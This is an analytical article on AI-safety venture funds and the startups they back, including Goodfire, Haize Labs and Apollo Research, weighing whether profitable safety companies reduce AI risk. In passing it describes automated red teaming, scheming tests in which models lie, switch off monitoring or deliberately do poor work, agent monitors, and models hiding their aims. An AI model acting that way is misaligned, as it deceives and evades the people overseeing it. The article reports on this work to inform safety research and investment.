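McCormick said in 2025 that he owned no shares in any of the leading laboratories, although Anthropic's price did not strike him as crazy. He also described a strategy called mission hedging, in which people invest in frontier AI companies and give their profits to safety work. If AI advances quickly and becomes more dangerous, their shares rise and they have more to give when it is most needed. The strategy makes sense even for someone who thinks the companies do harm, as long as the investment adds little to that harm. The safety benefit comes from the donations, so an investor who keeps the profits protects only their own finances.

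Lionheart's money probably made little difference to Anthropic, since the company had many larger investors. AIX Ventures, another of Fifth Era's eight funds, also holds Anthropic shares but makes no promise about safety. Even if the two funds invested for different reasons, their investments gave Anthropic the same kind of help.

The stake therefore shouldn't count as evidence that selling safety is profitable. Anthropic earns its money from selling access to AI models, so an investor could learn very little from its value about the prospects of a company that tests or insures those models. Lionheart's investors will rightly care about the total return, but anyone using it to judge AI safety as an investment would also need the return without Anthropic.

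## What the funded companies sell

Most of the companies these funds back sell tools for checking or limiting what an AI system does. Their customers range from the few laboratories that train the most advanced models to small businesses worried about hackers. The portfolios contain seven main kinds of product:

| Product | Companies | Who would pay | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Goodfire | AI developers, research institutes | A model behaves dangerously and nobody can see why |
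| Red teaming and evaluation | Haize Labs, Gray Swan, Apollo Research | AI developers, businesses that use AI | A model has a flaw or a hidden aim that normal use does not reveal |
| Proof of location | Lucid Computing | Organisations that must control where their AI runs | Data or chips end up in the wrong country |
| Standards and insurance | AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Companies that sell or use AI agents | An agent makes a costly mistake |
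| Identity | Alien Labs | Online services | AI agents pose as people |
| Private AI | Workshop Labs | People and organisations with sensitive data | An AI service leaks or misuses the data |
| Cyber defence | Chimera Cybersecurity | Small businesses | Criminals use AI to attack more targets |

For the last five groups, the table gives the buyers that each product seems to suit, not confirmed customers.

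### Goodfire

Before starting Goodfire, Eric Ho raised about $80 million for RippleMatch, his recruiting company. In late 2023, after leaving RippleMatch, he published *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a list of eleven kinds of business that might help prevent an AI catastrophe. He argued that a venture-backed company could grow faster than a donor-funded nonprofit but would also be more likely to fail. He guessed that a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. That is close to Forrester's forecast of 7% for governance software and far below the share that Juniper's market forecast implies.

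Several companies in the funds' portfolios now sell products like those Ho described. He suggested red teaming for hire, which Haize Labs went on to sell, and test environments for AI agents, which AgentHub sells. He also imagined a security program that would watch a user's emails and calls for scams, and Chimera Cybersecurity offers something similar to small businesses.

Interpretability software was second to last on the list. Ho thought the research was at an early stage, and expected an interpretability company to give its software away and charge businesses for security and support. A law might eventually force companies to explain their models' decisions, which would bring in more customers. Ho still chose this idea, and founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, who had led machine learning at RippleMatch, and Tom McGrath, who had helped start the interpretability team at DeepMind.

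A neural network turns text into long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Researchers run many examples through the model, record the numbers, and look for patterns that appear whenever a particular idea does. They can then watch for a pattern while the model works, or test whether they have understood it by strengthening or weakening it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as they expected. This could matter a great deal for safety because a model's written answers may be misleading. If a model had learned to hide an aim, its answers would not reveal it, but the aim might still show up in the numbers.

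By April 2025, Goodfire's Ember platform gave users direct access to these patterns. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) compares the technique to brain surgery. Goodfire has since moved towards training. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" for examining a model and its data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. In one experiment, Goodfire used interpretability to guide a language model's training and halved how often the model made things up.

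The platform's other main use is science. Some AI models outperform human experts at tasks in biology, so studying what they have learned can lead to discoveries. Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model that the company Prima Mente had built from epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire also works with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Better detection of Alzheimer's would be very valuable, but it wouldn't reduce a risk from AI.

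Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, announced the first.

| Date | Round | Lead investor | Dedicated or broader safety funds named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed, $7 million | Lightspeed | Juniper, Mythos | Deng |
| April 2025 | Series A, $50 million | Menlo Ventures | None | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B, $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital | Juniper | Goodfire |

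Anthropic joined Goodfire's Series A, making its first direct investment in another company. None of the three announcements gives Goodfire's revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of the valuation reflects current sales rather than hopes for future ones. Menlo gives a figure only for Ho's previous company, which had grown to more than $10 million a year in recurring revenue.

OpenAI also became interested in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Seyfferth (2026) summarised the story in German on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire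 für über 5 Mrd*.

OpenAI explored buying the company for five billion dollars, four times its February valuation, but no one has yet paid that price. A sale would have given OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a company that Anthropic partly owns.

Goodfire's success could still determine how well the earliest safety funds perform. Its seed announcement does not include a valuation, but if the investors bought 20% of the company for their $7 million, one who put in $250,000 would have started with about 0.7%. If the Series A investors then took 20% and the Series B investors 12%, that stake would have shrunk to 0.5%. It would be worth $6.3 million at the February valuation, or 25 times its cost. At a $5 billion valuation, it would be worth $25 million, as much as Juniper wants to raise for all of Fund II.

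### Which investors came first

Juniper and Mythos invested in Goodfire early, but apparently not before the large firms, since Lightspeed and Menlo were in the same seed round. Menlo invested through the Anthology Fund.

Goodfire named Juniper as a seed investor when it announced the round. Extruct AI, a company database, describes Juniper's investments in Goodfire and Haize Labs as "pre-seed", which would mean Juniper invested before everyone else. Goodfire's announcement is better evidence, and Juniper's first fund filed its notice with the SEC only five weeks before that announcement. If Juniper did invest first, it was probably only shortly before the others, unless Fitz and Bohm had invested their own money earlier.

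Halcyon has a stronger claim to have been first, because it offered Ho and Balsam career grants before Goodfire existed. McCormick has described Halcyon's investment in the seed round, but that is harder to confirm. Deng lists seven firms and "several notable angels" (people who invest their own money) but does not name Halcyon. McCormick may have been one of the angels.

Ralston launched SAIF on the day Menlo announced Goodfire's $50 million round, so if the fund holds Goodfire shares, it probably acquired them after the seed round.

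Haize Labs seems to follow much the same pattern. Simplify's jobs-site profile, *Haize Labs*, reports that the large venture firm General Catalyst provided a $12.5 million seed round in August 2024. Apollo Research is the main exception. Its first venture round came from specialist funds and individuals, and it named no large general venture firm among its investors.

### Haize Labs and Gray Swan

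In automated red teaming, a program writes thousands of prompts meant to make the customer's AI system reveal private data or break its rules. A second program scores the replies. The first program then varies the prompts that came closest to working until it has a list of attacks that succeed. The customer fixes what it can and runs the tests again.

Haize Labs sold red teaming, guardrails, evaluations and software for monitoring AI systems in use. BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Deloitte, Air Canada and Epic Games among Haize Labs' customers. There are few other AI laboratories like Anthropic and OpenAI, and Ho had warned in 2023 that red teaming for laboratories was probably a small market, even if each contract was large.

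On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software announced that it had bought Haize. Beacon is a Toronto company that buys small software businesses and adds AI to their products. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Haize's team will become Beacon's research group, led by Haize's chief executive, Leonard Tang. The group will build AI systems for the 45 companies Beacon owns, which serve customers "from campgrounds to construction companies".

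Beacon did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether Juniper and Halcyon made money. Beacon and the company it bought also shared an investor, General Catalyst, which had helped lead Beacon's $225 million round in June, according to BetaKit's *AI rollup company Beacon closes $225-million USD Series C round*. This connection may explain the unlikely pairing, and it makes the sale weaker evidence of what an unconnected buyer would pay.

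Haize may do a lot of good at Beacon, where a faulty AI agent could disrupt thousands of small businesses. The future of Haize's work for the laboratories is less clear. According to Simplify, Beacon has announced no plan for Haize's existing customers.

In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, places Gray Swan between red teaming and computer security. The two are becoming harder to separate because an attacker who tricks an AI agent can use whatever access the agent has.

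### Apollo Research's change of form

Apollo tests whether AI models scheme. In a typical scheming test, researchers put a model in a simulated workplace, give it a goal, and let it discover that it could achieve more by deceiving the people in charge. They then check whether it lies, switches off monitoring or deliberately does poor work. Apollo's customers are AI developers. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that Apollo's results appear in the safety documents for models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

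Apollo did this work as a nonprofit for about two and a half years. A fiscal sponsor, an existing charity, received donations on its behalf. Apollo was still inviting donors to get in touch in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (December 2024).

On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares to venture funds. Demand for its research and testing was growing quickly, and it did not expect to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also thought safety work needed to grow much larger to keep up with AI, and that companies could grow more easily than nonprofits. It expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it.

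Apollo now has a product called Watcher, which monitors coding agents. Watcher treats each agent as untrusted, much as an IT department treats an employee's phone. Security staff set rules for the whole organisation and can see what every agent is doing. Watcher looks for ordinary security problems and for agents that deceive people, claim work they have not done or go beyond their instructions. Apollo plans to sell first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents and to adapt its tools for other customers later.

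Apollo has tried to protect its original purpose by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of profit. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board has only three seats so far, so the other two directors can outvote him.

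The new company also bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had paid for that research, and without this payment the investors would have received it for nothing. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its mission, perhaps on research into scheming or helping others enter the field. Donors will keep funding part of the company's governance and research.

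Fifty Years led the seed round, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper and "SAIF". Apollo did not spell out that name, but Ralston's fund is by far the most likely match. The announcement does not give the size of the round but describes it as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take.

Hobbhahn warned of this kind of change in a 2023 reply to Ho. He said a company might start by testing the most dangerous models, then notice that many more customers wanted tests for ordinary ones. He still describes this danger in *The case for AGI safety products*, but he thinks the incentives have improved since late 2024, when models began to show early versions of the failures that researchers had predicted. Ordinary customers now sometimes run into these failures and may pay to prevent them. He considers monitoring the product most likely to both sell well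 and make advanced AI safer, but admits that nobody has verified this in practice.

Apollo Research has so far continued to work with the laboratories. In November 2026 it reported on a four-month pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators followed models through training, testing and use inside the company.

Luthien, another nonprofit that became a public benefit corporation, converted partly because the accelerator Seldon Lab accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also complained that grants arrive too slowly for a market in which businesses are quickly adopting coding agents. If other accelerators have the same rule, some founders will form companies to get accelerator support, whether or not their work suits a company.

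### Location, insurance, identity and privacy

Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where an AI model is running, Ralston writes. One way to produce such a proof is to lock a secret key inside a chip:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

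Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through fibre-optic cable. If the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A hospital could use this to show that patients' data never left the country. The hospital is probably an easier customer to win than a government enforcing export controls on chips, but enforcing those controls has more to do with the risks of advanced AI.

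AIUC certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and insures them, according to F4 Fund's *Seven Stars Ventures portfolio*. Suppose a software company wants to sell an agent that handles refunds to a bank that fears the agent will pay the wrong people. The certificate shows the bank that somebody has checked the agent, and the insurance pays if it fails anyway. Insuring the agent also gives AIUC a financial reason to find faults, because it may have to pay for any it misses, while an auditor that only certifies gets its fee either way. AIUC also has a reason to keep the standard easy enough for customers to pass, although an easy standard would cost it more in claims.

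DNV reports that Alien Labs verifies the identities of people and AI agents. Cheap AI lets one person run thousands of convincing accounts, which could flood a public consultation with fake comments or help a criminal open bank accounts. An identity company can check someone once and issue a credential that other services recognise. The credential can also show whom an agent works for, so that there is somebody to hold responsible. The main danger is that such a system could make it harder to stay anonymous online.

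Workshop Labs builds private AI for people and organisations with sensitive data. A law firm, for instance, might want help with its cases but be unwilling to send clients' files to an outside AI company. Large developers want this technology too. In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, which uses a computer's hardware to protect data while an AI system works on it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). The purchase suggests there is demand, but Workshop Labs may now have to compete with Anthropic.

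Chimera Cybersecurity sells to small businesses. Few of them can afford security staff, and AI makes it cheaper for criminals to target them. Chimera has the weakest link to AI safety in this group because its customers would need protection from hackers even if AI stopped improving. Several of SAIF's other companies are closer to AI safety. Superscout lists Astha AI, which controls what AI agents can reach; Mission Control AI, which helps companies govern "synthetic workers"; and SureMark, which protects people from deepfakes.

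### Which fund holds which company

Public sources link 22 companies to at least one of the three funds. Each entry below cites the source for that holding. A statement by the company or the fund is stronger evidence than a listing in a directory such as Superscout or Granted AI.

| Company | Juniper | SAIF | Halcyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHub | | Superscout | |
| AIUC | Superscout | Ralston | Fifth Era |
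| Alien Labs | DNV | | |
| Andon Labs | Superscout | | Granted AI |
| Apollo Research | Apollo Research | Apollo Research | |
| Archia | | Superscout | Granted AI |
| Astha AI | | Superscout | |
| Asymmetric Security | | | Startup Intros |
| Chimera Cybersecurity | | Ralston | |
| Confident Security | | | Fifth Era |
| FutureSearch | Superscout | | |
| Glacis | | Fundable | |
| Goodfire | Goodfire | Superscout | *Mike Mccormick* |
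| Gray Swan | Superscout | | *Mike Mccormick* |
| Haize Labs (sold 2026) | Superscout | | *Mike Mccormick* |
| Lucid Computing | Superscout | Ralston | *Mike Mccormick* |
| Mission Control AI | | Superscout | |
| Musubi Labs | Superscout | | *Mike Mccormick* |
| NewsGuard | | Superscout | |
| Softmax | Superscout | | *Mike Mccormick* |
| SureMark | | Superscout | |
| Workshop Labs | DNV | | |

The Halcyon column may include investments that McCormick made before the fund existed, because his profile lists them together with the fund's. The column leaves out Transluce and Fathom, two nonprofits that Granted AI counts in the portfolio.

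Ten of the 22 companies have money from at least two of the funds, and Goodfire, Lucid Computing and AIUC have money from all three. The overlap is especially large between Juniper and Halcyon, which has funded eight of Juniper's twelve companies.

Some overlap between portfolios is normal. A fund that invests $100,000 or $500,000 rarely fills a round by itself, and these investors know each other well enough to share introductions. But if there were hundreds of promising AI safety startups, two small funds would be unlikely to have backed so many of the same ones. In 2024 and 2025 there were probably only a few dozen companies that had a plausible safety purpose and could become large enough for a venture fund.

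SAIF's portfolio suggests the supply of companies is better at the earliest stage. Only four of its twelve named companies are also in Juniper's portfolio. More than half of SAIF's companies are still unnamed, and these are probably less well known and less likely to have several safety funds as investors.

### Sales of similar companies

In early November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy two AI startups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the prices at $400 million and $95 million. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices.

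Fiddler logs how AI agents reach their decisions, flags changes in their behaviour and keeps records for auditors. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attacks against models and agents and ranks the weaknesses it finds. These products are similar to Apollo's and Gray Swan's, so the prices are a rough guide to what those companies might sell for.

These prices are good for a small fund but not spectacular. If Juniper invested $500,000 in a company and ended up with 3% of it, a sale at Dreadnode's price would bring in about $2.9 million, nearly six times the cost. A sale at Fiddler's price would bring in $12 million, which is more than Fund II is known to have raised but less than half its target. SAIF's usual 1% stake, reduced to 0.8% by one later round, would be worth $760,000 at Dreadnode's price. SAIF would need four such sales to recover the roughly $3 million it has invested.

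Large technology companies have been buying AI security startups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. In August 2026, Anaconda, which makes software tools for programmers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

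These buyers wanted products that help ordinary businesses use AI without being hacked or embarrassed. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called safety "the bigger opportunity" compared with traditional security. By safety, he meant letting AI run at full speed with a human in control. A startup that monitors AI agents is more likely to find such a buyer than one that studies whether advanced models have hidden aims.

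None of the 22 companies is known to have closed. But most are only two or three years old, and a startup running on a $100,000 investment can shut down without anyone reporting it.

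## Whether profitable companies make AI safer

Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon rely on the same basic argument, that a fund can make AI safer by investing in companies that earn money from safety. The argument has four premises:

1. Customers will pay for AI safety.
2. What they pay for also reduces the most serious risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI.
3. The funds supply money or help that other investors would not have supplied.
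4. The companies keep their safety purpose as they grow.

A fund could make its investors rich even if only the first of the four premises were true, but all four must be true for it to take credit for making AI safer.

### Ralston's case for profit

In his late-2025 opinion article, Ralston complained that "safety" had become a dirty word in parts of Silicon Valley, where people called anyone who raised it a "decel", meaning an enemy of progress. He suggested changing their minds by making safety profitable, so that investors would back it to earn a return whether or not they worried about AI.

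He argued that people adopt a risky technology only when they trust it, and trust it only when it is safe, so companies that want AI to spread need safety products. If nobody reduces the risks, "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". He expected founders to find customers in business, education, medicine, media and government, because AI reaches into all of them.

Ralston supported this with two comparisons. About five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without hesitation, because decades of careful work made flying safe. Cybersecurity has become a $300 billion industry, and he argued that it helps the internet economy grow instead of slowing it down.

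He asked whether safety companies can become profitable and lasting businesses and answered "They must", arguing that philanthropy and regulation will not be enough alone. That is a reason to want such companies to succeed, but it doesn't show that they will. There is better evidence in the market, where businesses already spend billions of dollars a year on securing AI and CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay $400 million for Fiddler AI. Some customers will clearly pay, at least for products that protect them from their own losses.

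### Aviation and cybersecurity as precedents

Airlines have a commercial reason to be safe, because passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, but governments do not rely on that alone. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and pilots and mechanics need licences. After a crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes the cause, so every airline can learn from the accident. Companies must follow these rules whether or not their customers would pay extra for them.

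Aviation therefore supports only part of Ralston's argument. It shows that trust helps an industry grow, but much of that trust came from regulators and investigators whom no venture fund could have replaced.

The aviation industry also had many chances to learn, because each crash was obvious and left the rest of the industry intact to fix the fault. A powerful AI system that hid its aims might do harm for a long time before anyone noticed, or do so much at once that nobody could correct the mistake.

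Cybersecurity is the closer comparison. Most software reaches the market without a government certificate, and businesses buy protection mainly because a break-in would cost them money. Startups have grown into large companies by selling that protection. If AI assurance developed the same way, a safety fund could do well. But for Juniper's forecast of $276 billion by 2030 to come true, AI assurance would have to become almost as large as Ralston's figure for all of cybersecurity.

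The size of the cybersecurity industry doesn't show that computers are secure, since spending also rises when attacks get worse. Even rich and expert companies have serious security failures, such as the breaches at OpenAI that The Information reported.

Cybersecurity and AI safety also differ in who bears the harm. A business that loses its customers' data pays for much of the damage through lawsuits, repairs and lost sales, but a developer whose model helped someone make a dangerous virus would bear only a small part of the harm. Spending on cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence that people will pay to protect everyone else, because they buy it to protect themselves.

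### Risks without a natural customer

Ralston recognised this limit himself. He named three dangers that were "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions":

- Misaligned AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.
- Authoritarian lock-in, in which rulers use constant surveillance to keep power for good.
- Social fragmentation, when people can no longer agree on what is real.

He wrote that these need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

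This is a large concession, because the danger from misaligned systems is the main reason many people work on AI safety. It leaves SAIF with the more modest claim that its companies reduce some harms, while other institutions have to deal with the worst ones.

The strength of the commercial case varies with who would suffer and who could buy protection:

| Danger | Who would bear the loss | Who might pay to prevent it |
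|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks private data | The business and its customers | The business |
| An AI agent sends money to the wrong people | Mostly the business | The business or its insurer |
| A foreign government steals an advanced model | The developer and the public | The developer, perhaps with government help |
| An advanced model hides its aims | Potentially everyone | A few AI developers |
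| A government uses AI surveillance to stay in power | Its citizens | Hardly anyone, since the government is the one buying AI |

Commercial work on everyday problems could still help with larger ones later. In 2023, Eric Ho expected that many alignment startups would have to begin with short-term concerns, and that this would prepare them to tackle long-term risks. A tool that catches a coding agent deleting the wrong files might, with more work, catch one copying itself to another computer. Monitoring is the most promising example because the same records can contain evidence of both ordinary mistakes and deliberate deception.

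Ho also admitted that it is hard to make AI safer without making it more capable or easier to use. He preferred advancing safety and capabilities together to advancing capabilities alone. This preference makes sense if other companies will build more powerful AI anyway. It is less convincing if the danger is the speed of development, because a product that makes AI reliable enough for more businesses to use will also bring AI developers more money.

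### The gap between $67 billion and $250 million

Apart Research, founded by Juniper's Esben Kran, made a more optimistic case in early 2024 in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Apart compared more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, and concluded that safety work had a large opportunity to draw on commercial markets.

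It identified opportunities in four areas: making AI reliable and secure in use, understanding and monitoring models, aligning them with what users want, and defending society against AI-driven attacks. Its examples ranged from Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, to Siemens, and included CrowdStrike and Fiddler. CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler more than two years later.

The gap alone is weak evidence of an opportunity. Investors may put little into AI safety because they have overlooked it or because few customers want it. The post needed evidence of unmet demand, which the two totals don't provide.

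A commenter also objected that the $67 billion probably already included a great deal of work on reliability, security, monitoring, data protection and even interpretability. The commenter's own AI job mostly involved such work, though it had nothing to do with alignment. The post's author replied, "You are completely right", and said the main point was that the AI safety field makes too little use of commercial markets.

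The correction greatly changes the comparison. If only a tenth of the $67 billion went to reliability and security, that $6.7 billion would be nearly 27 times the figure for AI safety. On that assumption, companies were already paying for the kinds of safety that help them sell products. The author agreed that commercial AI "prioritizes reliability and security to a healthy level". This supports the claim that customers will pay, but it makes the funds' contribution less certain, since a new company selling reliability would enter a field that already had plenty of money. Safety work with few customers is more likely to be neglected.

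### Standards, public money and independent audits

Some researchers think the market needs firmer foundations before private companies can provide good assurance. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which drew on interviews with 15 people who work in or know the field, identified regulation and market forces as the two major forces that would turn assurance into a proper profession. But governments were moving towards deregulation at the time, so the report also advised assurance firms to explain how their services help clients win customers and revenue.

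That is good advice for a firm that needs sales, but it may lead the firm to reassure its clients instead of scrutinizing them. A client wants evidence that its AI is safe enough to sell, and an assurance firm that keeps finding reasons to delay the product may lose the contract. Groves and colleagues distinguish second-party assessors, who have a contract with the company they assess, from third-party assessors, who don't and are therefore more independent. Venture-backed assurance companies will usually be second-party assessors, because their income comes from such contracts.

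Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends professional standards, public registers of assessors, and oversight bodies that can investigate complaints and discipline bad assessors. It also recommends that funders support independent assurance at nonprofits and other organisations that serve the public. Public or charitable money could pay for tests of dangers that no customer worries about yet, and would let an assessor publish an unwelcome result without losing its main source of income.

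*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for the leading developers. Under this proposal, outside experts would check a developer's safety claims using confidential information, including model internals, training methods and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm inside the developer's offices even if it is never released to the public.

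The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company chooses to tell the auditor. AAL-2 requires more access and covers more of the company, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

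Brundage and colleagues expect both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, so their plan leaves room for the funds' companies. But it also includes much that companies could not supply themselves. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Governments would require audits when they buy AI for important uses, such as health and defence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

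Four of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from the rules it proposes, two at the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and two at Apollo Research. The paper recommends that government contracts require leading AI developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks, which would benefit an AI insurer like AIUC. The arguments for independent audits are strong regardless, but people at the funds' own companies evidently think private demand is not enough.

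OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access in a pilot. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo and Goodfire, which have backing from the safety funds, and the nonprofits METR and Transluce.

Apollo is looking for evidence that models could secretly work against their developers, one of the dangers that Ralston doubted profit could solve. This work counts in favour of the funds' argument, but nonprofits are doing comparable work in the same pilot, so not all of it needed investors.

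OpenAI also set limits. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. These are respectable terms for a voluntary arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

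Goodfire's part is less independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. By contrast, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for both the company and the public. Goodfire may help OpenAI fix more problems, while Transluce may do more to help outsiders decide whether to trust OpenAI.

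### What the funds' money adds

Additionality is the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. It can vary greatly between investments in equally useful companies.

Suppose two engineers have an idea for a tool that detects deception in AI agents. They have no product, and every investor they have asked has turned them down. A safety fund gives them $100,000, which raises the chance that they build the tool by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%.

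Now suppose a well-known founder with a similar idea is raising $7 million, and large venture firms want to supply all of it. The safety fund invests $250,000, or 3.6% of the round. Without the fund, the founder would still have raised $7 million from other investors. Perhaps the fund's advice and contacts raise the chance of success by one percentage point.

| | Unproven team | Crowded round |
|---|---|---|
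| Fund's investment | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Money the company would have had otherwise | $0 | $7 million |
| Added chance of success | 40 points | 1 point |
| Points added per $100,000 | 40 | 0.4 |

The first cheque does 100 times as much per dollar. The numbers are invented, but the difference would remain large under most reasonable assumptions.

A share, however, earns the same return whether or not the company needed the fund's money, and a round that large firms want to fill is often a safer investment than a team everyone has rejected. General partners who want to make money therefore have a reason to choose investments where their money makes less difference.

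SAIF's standard offer comes closest to the first example, since a founder with no seed funding may have few alternatives. But SAIF is very selective, and some of its founders could probably have raised money elsewhere. Juniper's part in Goodfire's seed round looks more like the second example, because Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures invested at the same time. Investors offered Apollo more money than it wanted in its round, so another investor could probably have replaced either Juniper or SAIF.

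The best case for additionality is the help Halcyon gave Ho before Goodfire existed, because he might never have started the company without it. But that help consisted of career grants and introductions, which a charity could have offered without owning a venture fund.

A fund can offer a company more than money. A specialist investor may understand an unusual technical idea sooner than a generalist, find the founders a first customer, or support them when they turn down profitable but harmful work. Such help would make a difference even in a round with plenty of other investors. It is hard to measure, though, and founders who want more money from a fund have an incentive to praise its advice.

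Large firms already finance companies with a safety mission when they expect a big enough return. Adekoya (2025), a review of four large venture firms, notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia backed Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion. That is more than 300 times the roughly $3 million that SAIF had invested by August 2026. A small safety fund can add little to the capital available to famous founders, so it should look for people the large firms haven't noticed yet.

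A fund's effect on safety also depends on what its investors would otherwise have done with their money. If Ralston would have put his into ordinary startups, SAIF directed more of it towards safety. If a limited partner would have given the money to nonprofits, the fund may have reduced grants for research with no customers. DNV probably wouldn't have given its $2.5 million to charity, but most limited partners are anonymous, so nobody outside the funds can make this comparison for them.

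### Later investors and the public benefit charter

Dedicated safety funds usually invest when a company is small, and they own little of it by the time it becomes important. Founders who start with the whole company and sell 20% in each of four rounds end up with 41%, before setting aside any shares for employees. New investors may also ask for board seats and a veto over major decisions, and SAIF, with 1%, and Juniper, with 3%, have almost no power to object.

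The new investors also pay a higher price, so they need the company to become much larger. Ignoring dilution, someone who invests at a $10 million valuation can triple their money if the company keeps its few specialist customers and sells for $30 million. Someone who invests at $1.25 billion needs the company to be worth $3.75 billion for the same return. That investor will often prefer a product that sells to thousands of ordinary businesses to one for five AI laboratories.

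In his 2023 reply to Ho, Hobbhahn of Apollo also described how a group might build a product solely to fund its safety research, then move its best people to the product because the company needs sales to survive. Each decision seems reasonable at the time, but eventually some investors have joined only for the product and some employees only want to ship it, which makes changing course very difficult. He advised founders to take money only from people who fully understand and support their mission.

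Another commenter took Hobbhahn to be saying that people could do better alignment work if they didn't worry about profits. The commenter agreed, but said this applied only to people with another source of money, and grants were scarce. That is a fair point about researchers who would otherwise have to give up, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens to the company several years later, when it has plenty of money and many people who want more.

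*AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* advises founders to protect themselves by taking outside investment late, writing the company's rules and investor agreements heavily in their own favour, and avoiding rapid growth until they have reliable sales, such as $1 million a year, and have tied their financial incentives to safety. This advice conflicts with the usual venture model, in which a startup raises money early and grows as fast as it can. A safety fund can't easily recommend this approach to every company without hurting its own chance of a large return.

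Many founders choose a public benefit corporation instead. Ho called it "the right move" in 2023, soon after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. He expected investors to be wary of more unusual forms of control. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and Apollo now is too.

Most venture-backed startups incorporate in Delaware, where directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of the people the company affects alongside those of shareholders. These directors can turn down a profitable contract or a high takeover offer for the sake of the company's public purpose with less fear of losing a shareholder lawsuit.

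But the charter mostly gives directors permission. Investors can still elect directors who care less about safety and could strike a different balance, and shareholders can vote to change the charter. The public has no right to enforce it. In a private company, shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares to sue, so SAIF could not sue with a 1% stake unless other shareholders joined it.

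Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* commits the company to regular safety audits, openness about its safety measures and work with the AI safety community. These commitments are useful because outsiders can complain if Goodfire breaks them, but a new chief executive could drop them much more easily than Apollo could remove its mission directors.

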